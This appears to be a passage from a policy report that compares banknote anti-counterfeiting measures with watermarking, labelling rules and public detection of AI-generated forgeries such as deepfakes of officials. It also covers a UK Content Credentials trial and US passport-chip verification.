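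Four conditions made the controls possible. A few companies made most of the equipment. Each central bank had only a few designs, and it could add a mark to them that machines could detect. Hardly anyone disputed the rule, because few people have an honest reason to print a realistic banknote, though some artists and designers complained that the detector would interfere with lawful pictures of money.

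The central banks also acted together through the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, whose *About CBCDG* lists 36 members. China and India are not members, but the group does include Japan and the United States, where companies that make many of the world's printers and image editors are based. An agreement with those companies affects products sold almost everywhere.

### Generators that refuse requests

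The nearest equivalent in generative AI is a program that refuses to depict an official or produce an official document. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of leading US politicians in the month before the 2024 presidential election. But early that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, got misleading pictures about the election in 41% of its tests of four image generators.

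OpenAI later relaxed its own rule. The image generator it released in March 2025 would depict adult public figures unless they opted out, partly because the company didn't want to decide who was important enough to protect. Within weeks, people were using it to make fake copies of India's national identity document, the Aadhaar card, and posting them.

### The duty to mark AI output

The European Union relies mainly on marking AI output. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of generators to mark the images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-made, and to make a detector available. An organisation that publishes a deepfake has a separate duty to tell people, usually with a visible or audible label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) rule out relying on the hidden mark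 to meet this duty, because people can't see it.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark the output of newly launched generators, and organisations must label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of generators launched before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

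The December date comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a late amendment that gave existing generators four more months. A company that ignores Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

The European Commission's code of practice on AI-generated content is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, and Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approved it as adequate a month later. Providers that follow it generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Free-form text needs only the watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Detectors must in principle be free, and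 are always free for journalists and fact-checkers. Signatories also promise to make the marks as hard to remove as they can, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

IPTC points out that only the C2PA standard meets the code's description of signed metadata, so a ministry's video and an AI-generated video may both carry Content Credentials. The ministry's credentials identify the publisher, while those from the generator record that AI was used. Viewers therefore can't tell from a message such as "this video has credentials" which kind of video they are watching.

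A European Commission (2026) list, updated on 18 November, shows 266 signatories, 103 of which have signed the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The image generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list, and neither is xAI. Article 50 still applies to them, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden label to the metadata of every file. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

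In India, rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 require AI tools to label synthetic content prominently and embed lasting metadata, with a unique identifier where that is technically feasible. Companies must also take reasonable technical measures to stop their tools from producing false documents or deceptive depictions of real people. Eight months later, the Indian government was warning about deepfake advertisements featuring the prime minister. The rules may have prevented other forgeries, but they did not stop forgers from making and publishing these advertisements.

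The three systems differ in how much they reveal about a creator. The European Commission advises companies not to process information about creators in order to mark content. The item numbers used in China and India are more like printer dots, since an investigator with access to a company's records could perhaps use them to trace a video to a user. This would help police find forgers, but governments could also use it to identify satirists.

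### The dispute over text watermarks

Text was the most controversial part of the European rules. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) describes a common way of marking it. The software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two groups and nudges the model towards one. If the two groups are equal, about half the words in ordinary text fall into the favoured group by chance, while the share in watermarked text might be 60%.

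| Length of text | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words in watermarked text | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 words | 400 | 480 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

A newsroom that ran 350 genuine short statements through this detector could expect one false alarm, and almost none with the longer texts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a different version that favours neither group. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks one with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the calculated numbers. This method also needs a fairly long text,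 and it works less well on factual passages, where often only one word is suitable.

Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026, and critics objected that interfering with a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the replies. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Anthropic cites a test by Google DeepMind, which devised the method. DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Both replies come from people with a stake in the rules or the technique, but the Gemini test is better evidence than the critics' argument from principle.

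The more serious problem for a ministry is that genuine messages will carry the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy up or translate a release could mark it as AI-made. Stan made the same complaint about proofreading. Anthropic replied the next day that light corrections contain too few of Claude's own words for the mark to register reliably. A translation does carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, although the European Commission lists translation among the minor changes that the law exempts from marking.

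A genuine flood warning that officials wrote in German and translated into Turkish with Claude could test positive for an AI watermark. The Commission's examples include AI-written safety warnings, which need no visible label if an official has approved them and the agency takes responsibility. A positive result is evidence that AI helped with the wording, but little evidence of who sent the message. A fake emergency text will usually be well under 150 words and carry no watermark.

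### Applying the four conditions to generators

A few companies run the most popular generators, but anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained model) and run it at home. The Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 to open-source AI systems but not to a model released on its own, whose developer is only encouraged to build in marks. When Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the code came with a watermark and a content filter, but users were free to run it without either. Old copiers without detectors eventually break down, but a downloaded model can be kept indefinitely and copied at no cost.

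A copier can recognise a banknote because the genuine note on the glass carries the central bank's mark. An image generator asked for an evacuation order usually has no original to examine, so its safeguards have to rely on whether the request or the finished picture looks like an official document. The forger of the Mississippi advisory invented even the signature.

The comparison works better when someone uploads a genuine document and asks a program to alter it, because the issuer could have put a mark in the original. Governments could ask AI companies to protect a short list of documents this way, such as passports, identity cards and emergency notice templates. The EU's online register of genuine identity documents would be a good place to start.

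A rule about faces is harder to agree on, because newspapers, campaigners and comedians all have lawful reasons to make pictures of politicians. The Commission treats an AI-generated video of somebody resembling a politician giving a speech as a deepfake that an organisation must label. A humorous picture that places a real politician in an invented scene to mock a policy needs only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil the joke. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media.

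A generator can't determine which of these uses a customer intends, and a joke may become a forgery when someone reposts the picture without its caption. A ban on depicting officials would also protect them from ridicule, which some governments would welcome. Companies have a much stronger case for refusing to produce fake passports, because that would inconvenience very few honest people.

Governments are also less united than central banks. Every central bank loses if people stop trusting banknotes, and state counterfeiting is rare. But political deepfakes can serve a government's interests, as with the pro-Kremlin clips of Ukrainian lawmakers and Donald Trump's Kharg Island video. The companies that signed the European code are more united because they all need detectors that work with one another by February 2027, but they have already taken different approaches to text. Anthropic is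 watermarking text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region, while OpenAI's plan covers material generated in the EU, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026).

### When there is no mark

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 doubtful videos, 50 genuine and 50 AI-generated forgeries. If its detectors find a mark on 60% of the forgeries, 20 forgeries remain among the 70 unmarked videos. The chance that an unmarked video is forged falls from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from reassuring.

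That assumes forgers choose their tools as other people do, but they have a reason to choose a generator that adds no mark. If only 10% of the forgeries carry one, 45 remain among 95 unmarked videos. The chance that an unmarked video is forged is then 47%, almost what it was before the newsroom checked. A newsroom rarely knows what share of forgeries carry a mark, so it should treat a missing mark as no evidence either way.

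The marks are still worth looking for because some forgers leave them in, as with the logo on the Philippine lockdown videos. A communications office can point to such a mark to explain quickly why a clip is fake, but it shouldn't teach the public that a clip without one is real.

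## Teaching the public a check they will use

Some forgeries get past every control in copiers and image generators, so issuers also rely on the people who receive banknotes to spot fakes. The euro area's central banks teach the public to feel, look and tilt. Croatian National Bank's *How to check euro banknotes?* (2023) tells people to feel the paper, then hold the note against the light and look for the watermark, the security thread and the see-through register, a number whose parts are printed on opposite sides of the paper. When they tilt the note, the silver stripe and the emerald number should change. Banco de España's *How well do you know your euro banknotes?* adds that a genuine note sounds different from ordinary paper when you wave it, and tells people to look for at least three features. The ECB advises anyone who still thinks a note is fake to refuse it.

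People can check a banknote by looking for something that every genuine note has. They don't need to know what mistakes forgers make, so the lesson stays useful when forgers change their methods. The check takes only a few seconds and needs no equipment.

### What people know and do

De Nederlandsche Bank has surveyed the Dutch public about banknotes since the early 1980s. For the latest survey, *Kennis en waardering van eurobankbiljetten in Nederland* (van Marwijk, Tollenaar and Verhulst, 2025), interviewers telephoned 1,013 adults. The table compares its results with those of Panteia's *Knowledge and appreciation of euro banknotes in the Netherlands* (2021) and with other 2021 figures.

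| Share of Dutch adults who | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the watermark as a security feature | 69% | 73% |
| Know what picture the watermark shows | 6% | 8% |
| Name the emerald number | 2% | 2% |
| Have never checked a note in private life | 59% | 56% |

Most people know that a euro note has a watermark, but a forger could put almost any picture there without their noticing. The campaign specifically covers the emerald number, a prominent feature, yet only 1% or 2% of people have named it in each survey since 2015. People name 2.6 features on average, of which 1.8 are correct. Some wrongly name the signature, which is only printed ink.

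An earlier Dutch survey found that 70% of respondents had not deliberately checked a note in five years. In 2025 the most common reason for not checking was trust in the notes (52%), followed by trust in the person handing them over (28%). Only 8% said they didn't know how. Confidence in the notes averaged 8.0 out of 10, and 70% of people gave at least an 8, up from 46% in 2011.

Central banks have made forgery so rare that the public has little reason to practise spotting it. If 14 in every million notes that change hands are fake, someone who receives two notes a day will receive a fake about once every 98 years.

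The campaign also depends on what people do after they find a fake. In 2025, 22% of the Dutch respondents said they had ever held a false or suspicious note. Of these, 28% gave it back, 13% threw it away, 10% took it to the police and 9% illegally spent it.

### How well people can tell a fake note

Two rates are needed to judge a checker. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the person calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine notes that the person calls fake. Somebody who rejected every note would have a perfect hit rate and be useless. Sensitivity, or d′, combines the two:

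d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. A rate of 84% becomes about 1 and a rate of 16% becomes about −1. Somebody who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly suspects 16% of genuine notes scores 1 − (−1) = 2. Somebody who is guessing suspects fakes and genuine notes at the same rate and scores 0. Jane Raymond, a psychologist who studies banknotes, treats 1.25 as reasonably good.

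Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues ran the largest test, reported in *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (2016). They gave 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in the Netherlands and Germany 200 notes each, in five stacks of 40. Twenty of the notes were counterfeits that police and banks had taken out of circulation. They told participants that most notes were genuine but that every stack contained at least one fake, and let them take as long as they liked.

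Consumers caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the genuine notes, while cashiers caught 88% and wrongly rejected 4.8%. These averages give a d′ of about 2.2 for consumers and 2.8 for cashiers. Consumers took an average of 6.3 seconds per note. People who reported checking more features caught more fakes, and older people did worse. The consumers probably did better than the general public would, since they were more educated than average and many of the Germans were attending Bundesbank events.

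Hit rates rose considerably with practice, from the early stacks to the later ones, although nobody had taught the participants anything. In *Counterfeit or genuine*, Jonker, Scholten and colleagues (2006) tested an educational CD-ROM and found that members of the public caught 88% of fakes without practice and 96% after it. In that experiment, a third of the notes were fake and participants learned their scores after each round. People don't get such feedback when they shop, and passport officers rarely learn whether they matched a face correctly.

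van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020), in *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, examined how much sight, touch and time each contribute. In one experiment, 63 members of the public and 14 central bank experts judged pictures of 60 notes, 20 of them fake, on a screen. In another, 30 members of the public and 10 experts handled the notes themselves, and half of the public group wore a sleep mask.

| How the public examined the notes | Approximate d′ |
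|---|---|
| Picture on a screen for half a second | 0.9 |
| Touch alone for about a second | 0.6 |
| Sight and touch for about a second | 1.8 |
| Sight and touch for up to 10 seconds | 2.4 |

Most people who saw a picture for half a second thought they were guessing, but they did much better than chance. Looking for up to 10 seconds didn't reliably improve scores, but extra time did help when people could touch the note. The groups who handled notes had only 15 members of the public each, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the advantage of combining the senses was large. Experts did much better than the public throughout.

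Banknotes were hard to judge on a screen because people couldn't feel them, hold them to the light or tilt them. People watching an official video normally have the same limitation.

### Where people look

Eye movements help explain why people miss fakes that have obvious faults. In *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication*, Raymond and Jones (2019) tracked the gaze of 26 British adults as they judged 33 genuine £5 notes and two counterfeits without touching them. The participants rejected 65% of the counterfeits and 14.5% of the genuine notes. The hologram was the best place to look, because on the counterfeits it was a piece of foil that neither changed nor reflected colours.

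Before they had seen a counterfeit, participants made 54% of their first glances at the Queen's portrait, which covers only 31% of the note. The forgers had reproduced the portrait well, and looking at it didn't improve scores. People who looked more at the hologram and less at the printed value were better at telling real notes from counterfeits (the correlation with d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.56). Knowing about the hologram may have helped them, though a correlation among 26 people isn't proof. Only 46% of participants looked at the hologram more often than its size would predict.

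The same habit is a problem with official videos, because viewers naturally look at the minister's face and generative AI imitates faces very well. The issuer has to direct their attention to something else.

van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021), in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, tried doing this with a pink frame. A representative panel of 422 Dutch people saw pictures of notes for one second each. Half the notes were genuine, and the others had a single fake feature, either the hologram or the emerald number. On some notes a pink frame surrounded the fake feature, on others it surrounded a genuine feature, and some had no frame. People caught more fakes when the frame was in the right place, even though the researchers had said it had nothing to do with whether a note was real.

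The improvement was small, and the task was so hard that d′ without a frame was only 0.39. In a repeat, 66 students could look for as long as they wanted. Their d′ without a frame was 1.73, and they showed the same benefit from the frame. But a frame around one feature may draw attention away from another. A forger could also print the frame, so it helps only if what is inside is hard to copy and people know what to look for there.

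### Suspicion without skill

The 2021 experiment also tested warnings. Before each block of notes, the researchers told participants that a third, a half or two thirds would be fake, although the true share was always half. When people expected more fakes, they caught more of them but also rejected more genuine notes. Their d′ did not reliably change. Psychologists call this a change in bias, because people became more willing to say "fake" without becoming better at telling fake notes from genuine ones.

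The shift in bias was statistically significant among the students (p = 0.029) but narrowly missed the usual threshold in the large panel (p = 0.088). The students' sensitivity also varied with the warnings, so suspicion may lead people to look harder when they have time.

Clean banknotes have a similar effect. In the Dutch and German test, they did not make cashiers or consumers better at telling fakes from genuine notes, although some central banks withdraw dirty notes sooner because they believe fakes stand out among clean ones. Cashiers given clean sets caught 0.87 more of the 20 fakes, but false alarms also rose. People rejected 14.7% of genuine notes that looked brand new, compared with 6.5% of all genuine notes.

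In everyday life, people are biased toward accepting notes as genuine. In an experiment described in the 2020 study, Wolfe and Van Wert found that people searching for an object missed it more than four times as often when it appeared in 1% of trials as when it appeared in 50%. This is called the prevalence effect. Fakes made up 10% of the notes in the Dutch and German test but are thousands of times rarer in circulation, so shoppers probably catch far fewer than 79% of them.

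Telling people to expect more fakes may not be enough to overcome this. In another experiment, by Lau and Huang, error rates depended on how often the object actually appeared, not on what the researchers had told participants. Van der Horst and colleagues therefore mention an unusual idea: central banks could release some counterfeits on purpose and reward people who report them, though they acknowledge that this would raise legal problems. Planting fake evacuation orders among the public would do more harm than good, but a ministry could run such exercises with its own press officers and with newsrooms that agreed to take part.

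### A million notes

Suppose people checked every note as carefully as in the Dutch and German test, and there were 14 fakes for every million genuine notes, the rate for 2025.

| Who checks | Fakes caught | Genuine notes rejected | Share of rejected notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers (79% hits, 8.3% false alarms) | 11 | 83,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Cashiers (88% hits, 4.8% false alarms) | 12 | 48,000 | 1 in 3,900 |

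At the two groups' combined false alarm rate of 6.5%, catching 11 fakes would still mean about 65,000 false alarms. The problem is the **base rate**, the share of fakes among everything people check. In the test, where a tenth of the notes were fake, about half of the notes consumers rejected were counterfeit. To match that share in circulation, people could wrongly reject only about one genuine note in 90,000.

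The ECB tells people that a note that fails their check is probably fake. That is true if they already had a good reason to be suspicious, such as paper that feels wrong or a stranger insisting on paying with a large note. It would be false if they tested every note in their wallet. Shops clearly don't turn away one genuine note in 20, so in practice people check rarely and accept notes they are unsure about. They can also correct a mistake by comparing the note with another or taking it to a bank.

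A press release about counterfeiting needs careful wording, because people who are frightened but not taught how to check a banknote would mostly refuse genuine ones. The ECB tells people that they need not be concerned but should stay vigilant, and it gives them a method for checking notes.

### Teaching people to spot deepfakes

Many campaigns against deepfakes teach people to look for mistakes such as strange hands, odd blinking or lips that don't match the words. Recent tests suggest that most viewers can't rely on such clues.

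*DF26* (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, 30 videos each, half of them fake. The volunteers could replay each video up to ten times. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fakes in the new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two earlier collections. Their accuracy on real videos was almost the same for all three collections, so they did worse on the newer fakes because those had fewer flaws to find, not because the volunteers had become less suspicious.

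*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a larger test with 16,038 AI-generated videos and 1,812 real ones. Three people judged each video and could examine a sheet of 16 still frames from it. They recognised 60.3% of the generated videos and mistook 22.8% of the real ones for generated ones. Videos from some generators were much easier to recognise than those from others.

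The table gives the d′ that follows from the average rates in each test.

| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers with banknotes in their hands | 79% | 8.3% | 2.2 |
| Students, easier of the two earlier deepfake collections | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.3 |
| Reviewers, crisis videos | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.0 |
| Students, newest deepfakes | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.8 |

People judge the newest deepfakes about as accurately as they judge a photograph of a banknote shown for half a second. The tests used different people and materials, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between notes and videos is wide.

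Training can help people spot a particular kind of fake, as it did with morphed passport photographs in the study by Robertson and colleagues. But advice about which mistakes to look for has to change whenever the generators improve, and a campaign takes months to reach the public. In the meantime, people who have learned the old clues may trust a video more because it has none of them.

General warnings have the same weakness as warnings about counterfeit notes. In 2022 the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported experiments in which warning voters about deepfakes made them disbelieve genuine videos but didn't help them recognise fakes.

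A communications office could easily mistake such an effect for success. Suppose people catch 60% of forged official videos and wrongly reject 23% of genuine ones before a campaign, then catch 80% and reject 43% afterwards. The office could truthfully announce that detection had risen by a third, yet d′, which measures how well people distinguish forged videos from genuine ones, is about 1.0 both times. If 10 in every 1,000 official-looking videos are forged, people now catch eight forgeries instead of six, but they also reject about 426 genuine videos instead of 228, and those could include evacuation orders.

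### What labels do to belief

Another approach is to put the information next to the video, so viewers don't have to find clues themselves. Most research so far is on labels that disclose the use of AI.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, reviews earlier experiments. In one, labels reduced people's trust in headlines even when the headlines were true, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. In another, labels reduced belief in AI-generated images, but all the images were misleading, so the researchers couldn't tell how a label would affect belief in a harmless one. Other experiments found little or no effect. If a ministry uses AI to translate its warnings, an AI label could make a true warning less believable.

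Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect, in which people find items without a warning more believable when other items carry one, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If platforms label some deepfakes of a minister, viewers may therefore trust the ones the platforms missed.

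These studies are only indirect evidence about labels that name the sender, which give a different kind of information. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues for such labels but does not test them experimentally. Signing an item can raise confidence in it even if most of the internet remains unsigned, so public bodies should sign the items where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements. The labels would work best in apps that people already use, so that checking becomes routine.

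Those apps don't yet present the information consistently. Microsoft's researchers made a picture with Content Credentials in February 2026 and posted it on several platforms. Their report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, shows that LinkedIn automatically displayed a "Cr" icon, which viewers could select for details. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, viewers instead saw an AI label that the person posting had chosen to add. A ministry would have to teach a different check for each app, whereas the ECB can teach one method because a euro note looks the same in every shop.

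There is also disagreement over how much a label should show. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that people should be able to inspect and challenge the record behind a picture, and that a simple badge isn't enough. Journalists and fact-checkers need that record, but somebody scrolling on a phone will probably give the label no more than the few seconds they give a banknote. The label therefore has to show the publisher's name first, with the details behind it.

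### Padlocks and company names

Browser makers have already tried to teach people to look for a sign of authenticity. For many years a padlock in the address bar showed that the connection was encrypted and that the site had a certificate for its address. In 2007 Stuart Schechter, Rachna Dhamija and colleagues published a test in which bank customers logged in to their bank's website after the researchers had removed the signs of a secure connection. None of them withheld a password. The researchers also removed a picture that each customer had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real page, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

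Customers had a clear positive check, a picture personal to them. But they had come to do their banking, and it is hard to notice that something is missing while doing something else.

Browsers also used to display a company's legal name beside the address if the company had bought a more expensive certificate. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the name could mislead. He legally registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the name of a well-known payments firm, and obtained a certificate for it. Google then hid the name from some Chrome users to test whether anyone used it. Most measures of their behaviour didn't change, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar.

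In 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a settings icon. Its research had found that only 11% of participants knew exactly what the padlock meant. Many people took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy, although by then nearly all phishing sites had one.

Website certificates still protect people because the browser checks them and blocks the page with a warning when one fails. Expecting users to notice a small symbol and interpret it correctly didn't work, and a "Cr" icon could easily fail for the same reason. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns that promotional material for C2PA has sometimes overstated what the technology does, which may lead the public to trust it too much.

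### The British trial

In May 2026 a member of the British parliament asked what the government was doing to authenticate its official media against deepfakes. In a June reply, published as the Cabinet Office's *Disinformation* (2026), the minister mentioned AI tools, verification systems and work with media partners, but no plan to sign anything. On 6 October, Government Communications announced that it would test Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks.

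The announcement tells the public, journalists and fact-checkers to use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect, a web page that reads the credentials in a file. People can use it to find out who made the content, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official government channel.

A reader who doubts a picture therefore has to know that the tool exists, save the picture, open another website, upload the file and understand the result. Visitors to the verification page of the US Embassy in Guinea had to do much the same. The announcement calls the check instant, and the software probably is quick, but the steps before it take time. Journalists can reasonably be expected to do this, but most other people won't.

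Dutch experience with banknotes supports this prediction. De Nederlandsche Bank has an app that helps people check notes, but when the 2025 survey asked how to recognise a genuine note, the share of respondents who mentioned the app rounded to 0%. The question was about features of the note, so some users may not have thought to mention an app, although 20% of respondents mentioned using some kind of aid.

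The announcement also overstates what the tool can do when it says people can verify that content "has not been changed in a misleading way". The software can't determine whether an edit is misleading, so a broadcaster's clip that leaves out half of a minister's instructions could still pass.

The trial is still useful because staff can learn to sign their output and newsrooms can start building the check into their work. It would be more useful if the government also counted how many people used the tool, how many reached a correct conclusion and how many gave up.

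### What to teach instead

The easiest rule to teach is one that people can apply without examining the message. The web page for De Nederlandsche Bank's *The Dutch support cash regardless of whether they use it* (2025) opens with a warning about scammers who claim to be from the bank. In it, the bank promises never to contact people by phone or email and never to ask them to transfer money. Anybody can apply this rule, even to a perfect imitation of the bank's president, and it causes no false alarms as long as the bank keeps its promise. A government could promise that no minister will ever ask for money on a video call, which would have given the victim in Singapore a reason to hang up.

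An evacuation order needs a different rule, because the government does have to send it and people have to act on it quickly. The most practical rule is to look for the order in one place people already know, such as a short web address for the ministry's public list or a phone line with a recorded message. This is a positive check, like feel, look and tilt for banknotes, because every genuine order should be there.

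People will need to have used the address before an emergency. A ministry could post school closures, road closures and holiday opening hours there, so that residents visit it for ordinary reasons. It should print the address on letters and signs and avoid changing it. The "feel, look and tilt" check benefits from people handling genuine notes regularly, an advantage that a verification page would lack if the public saw it only once every five years.

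An office can test the lesson before paying for a national campaign. It could recruit several hundred people who agree to take part in a study about local news, divide them at random and teach only one group. Both groups would then receive the same mixture of genuine and forged messages on their own phones over a few weeks. Most of the messages should be genuine, because people behave differently when half of what they see is fake. The office should measure how many forgeries people act on, how many genuine instructions they ignore and how long they take to decide. It should repeat the test six months later, when most participants will have forgotten the lesson.

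## Checking at the till, the border and the screen

More than half of Dutch adults have never checked a banknote in private life. The euro area can tolerate this because banks and other businesses that handle a lot of cash are legally required to check it, mostly with machines that central banks have tested. Border police could do the same for passports, and social media platforms for official videos, but both have been slower to start.

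### The duty to check notes before reissuing them

A bank must check that a deposited euro note is genuine and in good condition before paying it out again. According to the ECB's *Banknote recirculation by credit institutions and other cash handlers*, the current rules took effect in 2011 and also cover cash transport companies, and shops and casinos that stock cash dispensers. Either a machine or a trained member of staff can do the check, but notes checked only by staff may be paid out only over the counter, not through cash dispensers. That restriction seems sensible, since cashiers missed 12% of the fakes in the Dutch and German test.

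The machine must be of a type that one of the euro area's national central banks has tested. The ECB publishes a list of the types that passed, so a bank doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's claims about how well a machine works. If two companies handle the same notes, the ECB's decision requires national rules or a contract to specify which one is responsible for the check.

The rules also allow for false alarms. Since 2019 cash handlers have been able to run a note through the machine again if the result was unclear, and in October 2025 the ECB extended this to notes rejected as suspected counterfeits. Suppose a machine catches all 14 fakes in every million notes but also rejects one genuine note in 10,000, or about 100 per million. Only 12% of the rejected notes are then fake. If a second pass clears 90 of the 100 genuine notes, 10 remain with the 14 fakes, so most of the notes that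 reach the police or the central bank are counterfeit.

### Who loses money on a fake

Shops have no such duty unless they stock cash dispensers, but they do have a financial reason to check. Nobody compensates the last holder of a counterfeit, so whoever fails to notice it may lose its face value. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, built a mathematical model of how this affects people's behaviour. In the model, each person chooses how much effort to put into checking a note, and weighs that effort against

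expected loss = κ × (1 − v) × δ × Δ

where κ is the share of notes that are fake, v the chance of catching a fake, δ the chance that the next recipient catches it, and Δ the face value. Suppose that one note in 10,000 is fake, the person catches 60% of fakes and the next recipient catches half. The expected loss is 0.04 cents on a $20 note and 0.2 cents on a $100 note.

Someone who accepts a fake banknote loses money only if the next recipient notices, so checking carefully is worthwhile only if other people check too. Quercioli and Smith call this the hot potato game.

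Counterfeiters also make high-value fakes better because they earn more from them, but the model predicts that people's extra care more than makes up for the extra quality. It also predicts that people will hardly look at the lowest-value notes.

The best evidence for this comes from the Federal Reserve. American banks send it their worn and surplus notes, so any fake that arrives has got past everybody else. The share of discovered fakes that the Federal Reserve catches is highest for $1 notes and falls steadily up to $50, even though low-value fakes tend to be the crudest. People apparently miss bad $1 fakes because they don't look. The share rises again at $100, perhaps because some of those fakes are good enough to fool bank tellers.

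The model fits recent euro figures less well. Quercioli and Smith found that between 2002 and 2013 the counterfeiting rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200 note. They attribute this to the care people take with very large notes. In 2025 the two rates were fairly close, at roughly 11 to 16 per million for the €500 note and 17 per million for the €200 note.

It isn't surprising that many cashiers only glance at a note, because the amounts at stake in each payment are tiny. From American data, Quercioli and Smith estimate that the marginal cost of checking, meaning the cost of catching a slightly larger share of fakes, peaks at about a quarter of a cent for the $100 note. Under their assumptions, the total effort spent on a note is worth at most half of that, which pays for a quarter of a second at a wage of $18 an hour. The two-second check that de Heij allows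 a shop would cost one cent at the same wage.

Making a check easier is therefore better than urging people to try harder. In the model, an easier check lets people spend less effort, catch more fakes and face fewer of them. Heavier penalties for counterfeiters also reduce counterfeiting, but they lead people to check less. Canada may have benefited from an easier check when it introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s. The rate of counterfeits passed to the public fell by 99% from its peak for four of the five denominations and by 93% for the $100 note. However, the drop was temporary, and the new notes were also harder to print.

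Banks are different because their staff follow a procedure. Tellers told Quercioli and Smith that they had no incentive to look harder at large notes. The European rules therefore set the quality of a bank's checks directly, rather than relying on the possible loss of fifty euros to make the bank careful.

### Passport chips that nobody checked

In 2002 the US Congress passed a law requiring visitors from Visa Waiver Program countries to carry passports with secure chips. By the time the requirement took effect in 2007, the State Department was also putting signed chips in American passports. But nobody had made sure that border officers could check the signatures. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most ports of entry had no equipment to read the new passports.

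GAO's *Border Security* (2010) found that the State Department had good controls for signing passport chips, but that the Department of Homeland Security couldn't fully verify the signatures. Some ports had no readers, and the department had not built the necessary software or collected other countries' certificates. GAO pointed out that the inspection process limits how useful a security feature can be.

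Homeland Security accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to build the software and to obtain the certificates. In 2011 its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said that other work had taken priority, and in January 2014 it decided not to build the system. CBP doubted that the extra security was worth the money, because officers already checked the fingerprints and personal details of visitors with visas and those from Visa Waiver countries. For American passports, officers could compare the details with the State Department's records.

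This argument had some merit, since looking up a passport in the issuer's database is a strong check. But CBP could do this only for American passports. For foreign passports, the signature was the main evidence that another government had written the data on the chip.

In February 2018 Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill wrote to CBP to complain that it still couldn't tell whether somebody had forged or altered the data on a passport chip. More than 120 countries and other issuers had put over a billion passports with these chips into circulation, according to *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2018). The senators asked CBP to find out what the system would really cost and to start authenticating passports by January 2019.

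CBP missed that date by more than three years. It began verifying signatures in June 2022, 15 years after it started requiring the chips. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security* gives the early results. CBP had validated more than three million passports and could check those of every Visa Waiver country except Andorra. The system had contributed to 12 arrests.

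Twelve arrests in three million passports is four per million, lower than the rate of counterfeits among euro notes. But this figure leaves out forgers who stayed away because they expected the check, and nobody knows how many fake chips got through in the previous 15 years, so the low rate may not show that CBP was right to doubt the benefit.

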